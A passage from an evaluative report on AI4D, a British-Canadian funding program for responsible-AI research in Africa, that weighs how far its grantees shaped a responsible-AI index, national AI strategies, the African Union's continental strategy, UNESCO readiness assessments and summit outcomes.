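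Another problem is that grantees' own work can count towards a country's score. The first edition gave credit for research done outside government, and it highlighted a study of gender bias in AI assistants by CIPIT, AI4D's policy hub in Kenya. The second edition still has a pillar for civil society. AI4D can therefore raise a country's score by funding an active think tank there, even if the government ignores the think tank's work. The effect is probably modest, since this pillar seems to have carried only a fifth of the weight in 2024, but even a small gain adds a country to a count of "improved" countries.

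Grantees are also involved in the grading. Four recipients of AI4D money collaborated on the first edition: the KNUST lab in Ghana, Research ICT Africa, LIRNEasia and EWMI. LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) describes how the organization supervised country researchers in its region. Adeleke, the Center's co-founder, sat on the committee that developed Nigeria's AI strategy, which the index later praised.

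None of this shows that anyone inflated a score. Three of the Center's staff joined the working group on South Africa's AI strategy, and South Africa still scored below the world average. Reviewers also check the researchers' work. But the Center depends on AI4D for its main projects, so an outside audit of a sample of countries would be a cheap safeguard.

Comparing countries' 2026 scores provides almost no evidence of AI4D's effect. Of the four countries where FCDO reported "deep policy engagements" by AI4D's policy hubs, Kenya (39.53) and Ghana (38.43) scored above the world average, while South Africa (29.68) and Senegal did not. The scores describe conditions in 2025 rather than change over time, and four countries are too few to reveal a pattern. AI4D also tends to work where governments are already interested in AI policy, and other organisations were active in the same places. Germany's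 aid agency GIZ, for example, supported a network for policymakers from Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. Egypt and Morocco also scored above the average, though neither hosts an AI4D lab.

A better test would compare changes in these four countries with changes in similar African countries where AI4D did little, using one scoring method throughout. Even this comparison would miss some of the program's effect, because the 2024 scores use evidence up to November 2023, nearly three years after the first phase began.

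FCDO will not get many more chances to measure progress this way. Adams and colleagues planned annual editions, but the second, due in early 2025, came out in July 2026. If the next one also takes two years, it will appear in mid-2028, less than a year before the second phase ends.

### Why use it at all

Despite these problems, FCDO's choice of the index is understandable, because there are few alternatives. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviews nine indexes, but several serve quite different purposes. The Oxford Insights ranking covers more countries than the Global Index, but it measures how ready governments are for AI, while the Global Index focuses on human rights. The closest rival is probably the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, which rates national policies against democratic values. It started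 with 30 countries and expanded to 50, whereas the Global Index has covered about 40 in Africa alone since its first edition.

Local researchers are another advantage, since they are more likely to find a ministry's guidelines or a small public program than someone searching from London or Ottawa. But one researcher may search harder than another, so a change of researcher could move a country's score. The Center's open call for the second edition drew more than 1,000 applicants. But it reserved its funding mainly for poorer and underrepresented countries and asked for unpaid help elsewhere, according to the Global Index on Responsible AI's *Invitation to Collaborate*. This could make the evidence less even between rich and poor countries.

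The best reason to keep the index is that the Center publishes the country data behind it. FCDO could use that data to count how many countries have made a framework binding or begun to implement one. That count would track FCDO's stated goal of getting governments to enact responsible AI policies much more closely than the total score does.

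## Grantees in national strategies, the African Union, UNESCO and AI summits

In its April 2025 review, FCDO reported that AI4D evidence had informed 11 new policies or regulations in a year. It also credited grantees with helping to draft the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and the national AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, and with helping to implement Benin's strategy and a UNESCO framework. FCDO does not list the 11 policies or regulations, and the strategies and framework it names total nine.

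FCDO also describes the grantees' role inconsistently. In the same paragraph, it writes that governments "consulted" them on drafts and that they "contributed to drafting". A government can consult hundreds of people on a strategy that a handful write. Influence can be ranked at four levels, from lowest to highest: a government consults a grantee, the grantee drafts text, the government adopts the text, and the government carries out the policy. A well-funded national strategy is weak evidence of a grantee's influence if the grantee only attended a workshop on it.

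### Six national strategies

Two overviews help establish the status of each policy. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, list the AI strategies that African governments have adopted and ask what the strategies are for. Onunwa and Shehu (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, score 20 countries as of October 2025 on 12 criteria, such as budgets, laws and monitoring.

| Country | Evidence that a grantee took part | Grantee's likely rung | State of the policy |
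| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ghana | Head of the KNUST lab contributed | Consulted, perhaps drafted | Strategy dated 2022; no enforceable AI law by October 2025 |
| Kenya | FCDO reports "deep" engagement by a policy hub | Consulted | Strategy launched in March 2025 with a large budget |
| Nigeria | Co-founder of the Global Center on AI Governance sat on the committee | Probably drafted | Published; no dedicated budget by October 2025 |
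| Senegal | FCDO reports "deep" engagement by a policy hub | Consulted | Strategy dated 2023, with a costed rollout plan |
| South Africa | Three of the Center's staff joined the working group | Probably drafted | Draft policy published in April 2026 |
| Uganda | FCDO's statement only | Unclear | Unclear |

The evidence in the second column comes from FCDO and the grantees, not from the six governments. It makes the grantees' participation credible in most of these countries, but it includes no example of a passage that a grantee wrote and a government kept.

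FCDO also presents all six contributions as the work of "this year alone", meaning the year to March 2025, but Ghana's and Senegal's strategies are older than that. Grantees may have worked on revisions, or FCDO may have counted help with implementation, which it also reports for both countries. South Africa did not yet have a national strategy for FCDO to count. Its government published a draft policy only in April 2026, a year after FCDO's review, according to *South Africa's Draft national AI policy* (Whitehead, 2026). *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (Williams, 2026) describes the country as still "at framework stage" in December 2026.

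Kenya's strategy best fits FCDO's claim, since the government launched it in the last month of the review year. It is also the closest of the six to the top rung. The government committed 152 billion shillings (about USD 1.1 billion) up to 2030 and has since published an implementation roadmap. But most of the money is for infrastructure. One of the main targets, more than 100,000 km of optic fibre by 2027, belongs to a network program whose first two phases had already connected all 47 counties, Williams reports. Kenya would probably be laying that cable without an AI strategy, and almost certainly without AI4D. The policy hub more likely influenced the passages on ethics and inclusion, which Onunwa and Shehu describe as principles without binding rules.

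Besides sitting on Nigeria's strategy committee, Adeleke trained policy analysts at the government's information technology agency, according to the Global Center on AI Governance. The training is modest but useful, because those analysts will have to turn the strategy, which still lacks a legal basis, into rules.

Most of the countries closest to binding AI laws are not on FCDO's list. Yilma and Wodajo found a legislative process under way in only two countries, Ethiopia and Morocco, and Morocco had started its bill without first having a strategy. Onunwa and Shehu also report a draft AI bill in Kenya.

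### Who wrote the African Union's strategy

The African Union (AU) case is better documented, because the AU named the people who worked on its strategy. That work began without AI4D in 2019, a year before the program started, when African communications ministers meeting in Sharm El Sheikh asked for a working group to study a common African position on AI. Egypt chaired the group, which first met in February 2021 and then went quiet. In May 2022 it emerged that the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, and an AU panel on emerging technologies were drafting a strategy. Yilma and Wodajo write that it was unclear whether this was the same process or a separate one.

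By then AUDA-NEPAD had an AI4D grant of CAD 342,800 to help create a model AI policy, which AU heads of state were supposed to ratify in 2022, according to AI4D's *Strengthening policy and research bridges to enhance responsible artificial intelligence policy*. An AUDA-NEPAD official described the work more ambitiously, as a collaboration with IDRC on an AI strategy for the whole union.

The work took longer than planned. AUDA-NEPAD released a draft white paper and roadmap in February 2024, Research Professional News reported in *Experts call for thoughtful regulation*. The agency developed both with IDRC's support and used them to call for a continent-wide strategy, according to IDRC's *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*.

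That same month, however, the AU's Executive Council told the AU Commission, the union's secretariat, to speed up its own work on a strategy. The Commission's infrastructure and energy department led the drafting, and the Council adopted the strategy in Accra in July 2024. The AI4D grant aimed most directly at continental policy produced AUDA-NEPAD's *AI Roadmap for Africa*, published in February 2025 as a "complementary resource" to that strategy.

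AI4D influenced the adopted text of the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) mainly through individuals. The acknowledgments list about 45 people who made substantive contributions, in addition to the Commission officials who led the work. Most are officials from AU bodies, regional blocs and member states. Four have a clear link to an AI4D grantee. Three of those four worked for AUDA-NEPAD, but they may have contributed simply as AU staff, since Barbara Glover, who runs AUDA-NEPAD's IDRC-funded project, is not listed.

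The fourth is Rachel Adams, who led the African Observatory on Responsible AI in AI4D's first phase and now heads the Global Center on AI Governance. In *Africa's New AI Strategy* (2024), the Global Center claims a "pivotal role" and says Adams and a colleague, Ayantola Alayande, were deeply involved in drafting and consultation. The AU does not name Alayande, but Adams is one of only three people it lists without an institution, along with Lishan Adam and Linda Bonyo. The Commission probably brought in all three as outside experts, who often write much of the text, so Adams very likely drafted some of it. The Council adopted the document she worked on, but it is not public which parts she wrote.

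Other organisations have at least as strong a claim to credit for the African Union's strategy. Five of the named contributors came from UNESCO. The AU's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) acknowledges UNESCO's technical and financial support, though the final version mentions only the technical support. The UN Economic Commission for Africa, the African Development Bank and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments, also contributed. The OECD hosted a dialogue in March 2024 that drafters of the strategy attended. The AU's acknowledgments do not thank IDRC, Sida or FCDO.

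If AI4D deserves some credit for the strategy, most of it should go to the first phase. The second phase began on 15 April 2024, but drafters were already meeting the OECD in March, and the AU had a full draft ready for validation by 9 May. Yilma and Wodajo date most of the work to between April and July, so part of it did fall in the first year of FCDO's program. But Adams had built her expertise and reputation earlier, with money from IDRC and Sida.

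Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the AU Commission, told the Executive Council that the strategy would be one of the AU's "advocacy instruments" in negotiations over the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. Yilma and Wodajo conclude from this that the strategy was never primarily meant to govern AI in Africa. They also doubt that it had much effect on the Compact, whose main results for AI were a scientific panel and a global dialogue.

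The AU plans to implement the strategy in phases from 2025 to 2030, according to the OECD, and has asked member states to write national strategies. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which draws on a workshop with officials from 12 countries, reports that most member states still have no strategy and that those with one are struggling to put it into practice. AUDA-NEPAD has a further grant to help member states, which AI4D describes in *Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in African Union Member States*. IDRC alone funds the grant, although FCDO lists support for AUDA-NEPAD among the joint program's achievements.

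### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. UNESCO helps countries apply it with a Readiness Assessment Methodology, a questionnaire on a country's laws, skills and capacity to develop AI ethically. A team consults ministries and local experts, identifies gaps and recommends how to address them.

UNESCO appointed the African Observatory to lead this work in Botswana, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa and Zimbabwe, according to the Global Center on AI Governance. The Center counts all nine among its 2024 achievements, but it had completed only four by early 2025, and only those for Kenya and South Africa were public. This also weakens the Center's claim that nine UNESCO readiness reports cite its index, because at least five of them must have been unfinished.

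The appointment is good evidence of the Observatory's reputation, since UNESCO could have hired a consultancy or another university. It is weaker evidence of influence on policy, because UNESCO designed the method, which limits how far the Observatory can set the agenda, and because governments can ignore the recommendations.

The assessment also came late in some countries. Mauritius has had an AI strategy since 2018 and Rwanda an AI policy since 2023, so an assessment could mainly affect later versions. Mauritius began work on a new plan in July 2025 and could use the findings in it. Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe were still at the drafting stage in October 2025, according to Onunwa and Shehu, so the assessments could probably matter most there. South Africa published its draft policy after its assessment, but it is not clear that the drafters relied on the assessment.

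### What AI4D has done at summits

AI4D has appeared at most of the big international meetings on AI since 2023, usually as a program that governments were funding. After the UK's announcement at Bletchley in 2023, the Funders Collaborative took part in joint announcements at the G7 summit in Puglia in 2024 and the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, according to FCDO. At the G7 summit in Canada that June, IDRC's funding for computing power was in addition to a CAD 16 million Canadian commitment to AI4D. The funders announced a safety hub and the AI Evidence Alliance alongside the G20 ministerial meetings in Cape Town in September and October.

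Grantees were more visible at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The Global Center on AI Governance runs the secretariat of a network that works with GIZ and is made up of AI policymakers from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India. The network's members spoke in summit sessions, held a closed-door discussion on regulation, infrastructure and safety, and wrote up their conclusions. The Center also helped launch the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of 15 organisations. Speakers at the launch included Kenya's technology envoy and an official from India's national AI program, according to the Center.

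AI4D has left a clear trace in only one agreed text, the G7 leaders' statement of 2025. IDRC reports that the leaders said they intended to expand the Funders Collaborative. This is a real result, but it concerns an association of donors. Canada hosted the summit and IDRC belongs to the Canadian state, so the statement mostly reflects IDRC's access to its own government. Neither the funders nor the grantees have pointed to wording from Bletchley, Paris, the G20 or India that came from a grantee's research.

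### The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security

The safety hub announced in Cape Town is AI4D's most direct attempt to change this. IDRC says it is the first AI4D lab devoted to policy and governance, and it is partly meant to get African priorities into international debates on AI safety. It covers both safety (making systems work reliably) and security (protecting them from attack).

The University of Cape Town, which hosts the Hub, lists targets rather than results under the heading "Impact & Outcomes". The Hub aims to produce at least six publications, train at least 20 researchers from seven or more countries, and have "tangible influence" on policy in at least two African countries.

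So far the Hub has held a launch event and begun a project on the harm that AI does to women and girls. Researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" and use what they hear to build a classification and a register of these harms. This could fill a gap, because general lists of AI risks may miss local problems. In its report on the year to February 2026, the Global Center on AI Governance describes the project as under way and attributes no finished publication to the Hub.

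The Center does highlight a white paper on an African agenda for AI safety, led by its researcher Samuel Segun. The paper covers risks such as disinformation, surveillance and cybercrime, and proposes a five-part action plan. But the Center published it before the partnership that created the Hub, so it should not count towards the six.

### Do donors steer the agenda?

Some African scholars worry about the influence of outsiders on policies like these. In a collection of articles on the subject introduced by Yilma and Wodajo, Jake Effoduh argues that African governments practise "normative mimicry", copying rules from richer countries because they depend on outside institutions and have limited freedom to choose their own policies. Nanjala Nyabola criticises research on AI in Africa that challenges the global economic order while relying on Western ideas about ethics, although she thinks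 the ethical direction of the AU's strategy is right. Yilma and Wodajo call the AU's process rushed and opaque, and ask how far donors and technology companies shape priorities through "soft influence".

Their criticism is aimed at donors in general, but an event from AI4D's first year under FCDO shows how such influence could work. In December 2024, FCDO and Google organised a conference on AI in Africa at Wilton Park, an English country house, in association with the African Observatory. According to Wilton Park's *Successfully Harnessing AI in Africa*, the resulting proposals included a Google-led plan for national AI training and an FCDO-led plan for using AI in African science. FCDO later launched a program on AI for science. It also cited the conference in the part of its review that measures researchers' influence on policy. African participants may well have wanted both plans, but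 the priorities closely matched the hosts' own.

The AU strategy shows less sign of steering. African ministers asked for a common position before AI4D existed, and officials heavily outnumbered outside experts among the strategy's contributors. The AU does say it will consider the EU's AI Act and Canadian and British AI laws as examples of good practice, although Canada had not enacted its law and the UK had not introduced one. This looks like the mimicry that Effoduh describes, and two of the three examples come from AI4D's funders. But nothing links the passage to a grantee, and copying also happens without AI4D. Ethiopia's state AI institute is drafting the country's AI bill, which closely follows the EU's approach, and FCDO claims no role in it.

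The program's defenders reply that African researchers would otherwise have little say. IDRC presents AI4D as a way for local experts to solve their own countries' problems and for the global South to lead in international debates. Spiniello (2026) notes in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* that countries with less AI capacity have had limited ability to shape international rules. Groups without a seat in the process also had difficulty gaining access to the AU. Shilongo, writing for the Mozilla Foundation with two African civil society groups, reported that the AU had not answered their open letter about AI policy. UNESCO, the OECD, GIZ and Google would still have been advising African governments without AI4D, and Adams's place might have gone to a foreign consultant.

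This is a good argument for funding African researchers, but it does not show that they are independent of their funders. Better evidence would be a grantee that publicly opposed a British or Canadian position on AI and kept its grant. FCDO reports no such case, though it has little reason to publicize one.

Strategies have been criticised for not being binding, but a strategy can be the first step towards a law. The European Commission published an AI strategy in 2018, years before the EU passed its AI Act. Yilma and Wodajo accept this, but see few African governments taking the next step. Money is another obstacle, because most of the governments that Onunwa and Shehu studied rely on donors or general technology budgets to pay for their AI plans. Kenya has a large AI budget, an AI4D policy hub and a draft AI bill, so it is probably the best place to find out whether the program can influence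 binding rules. If the bill passes, the hub could show which clauses it proposed and which of them Parliament kept.
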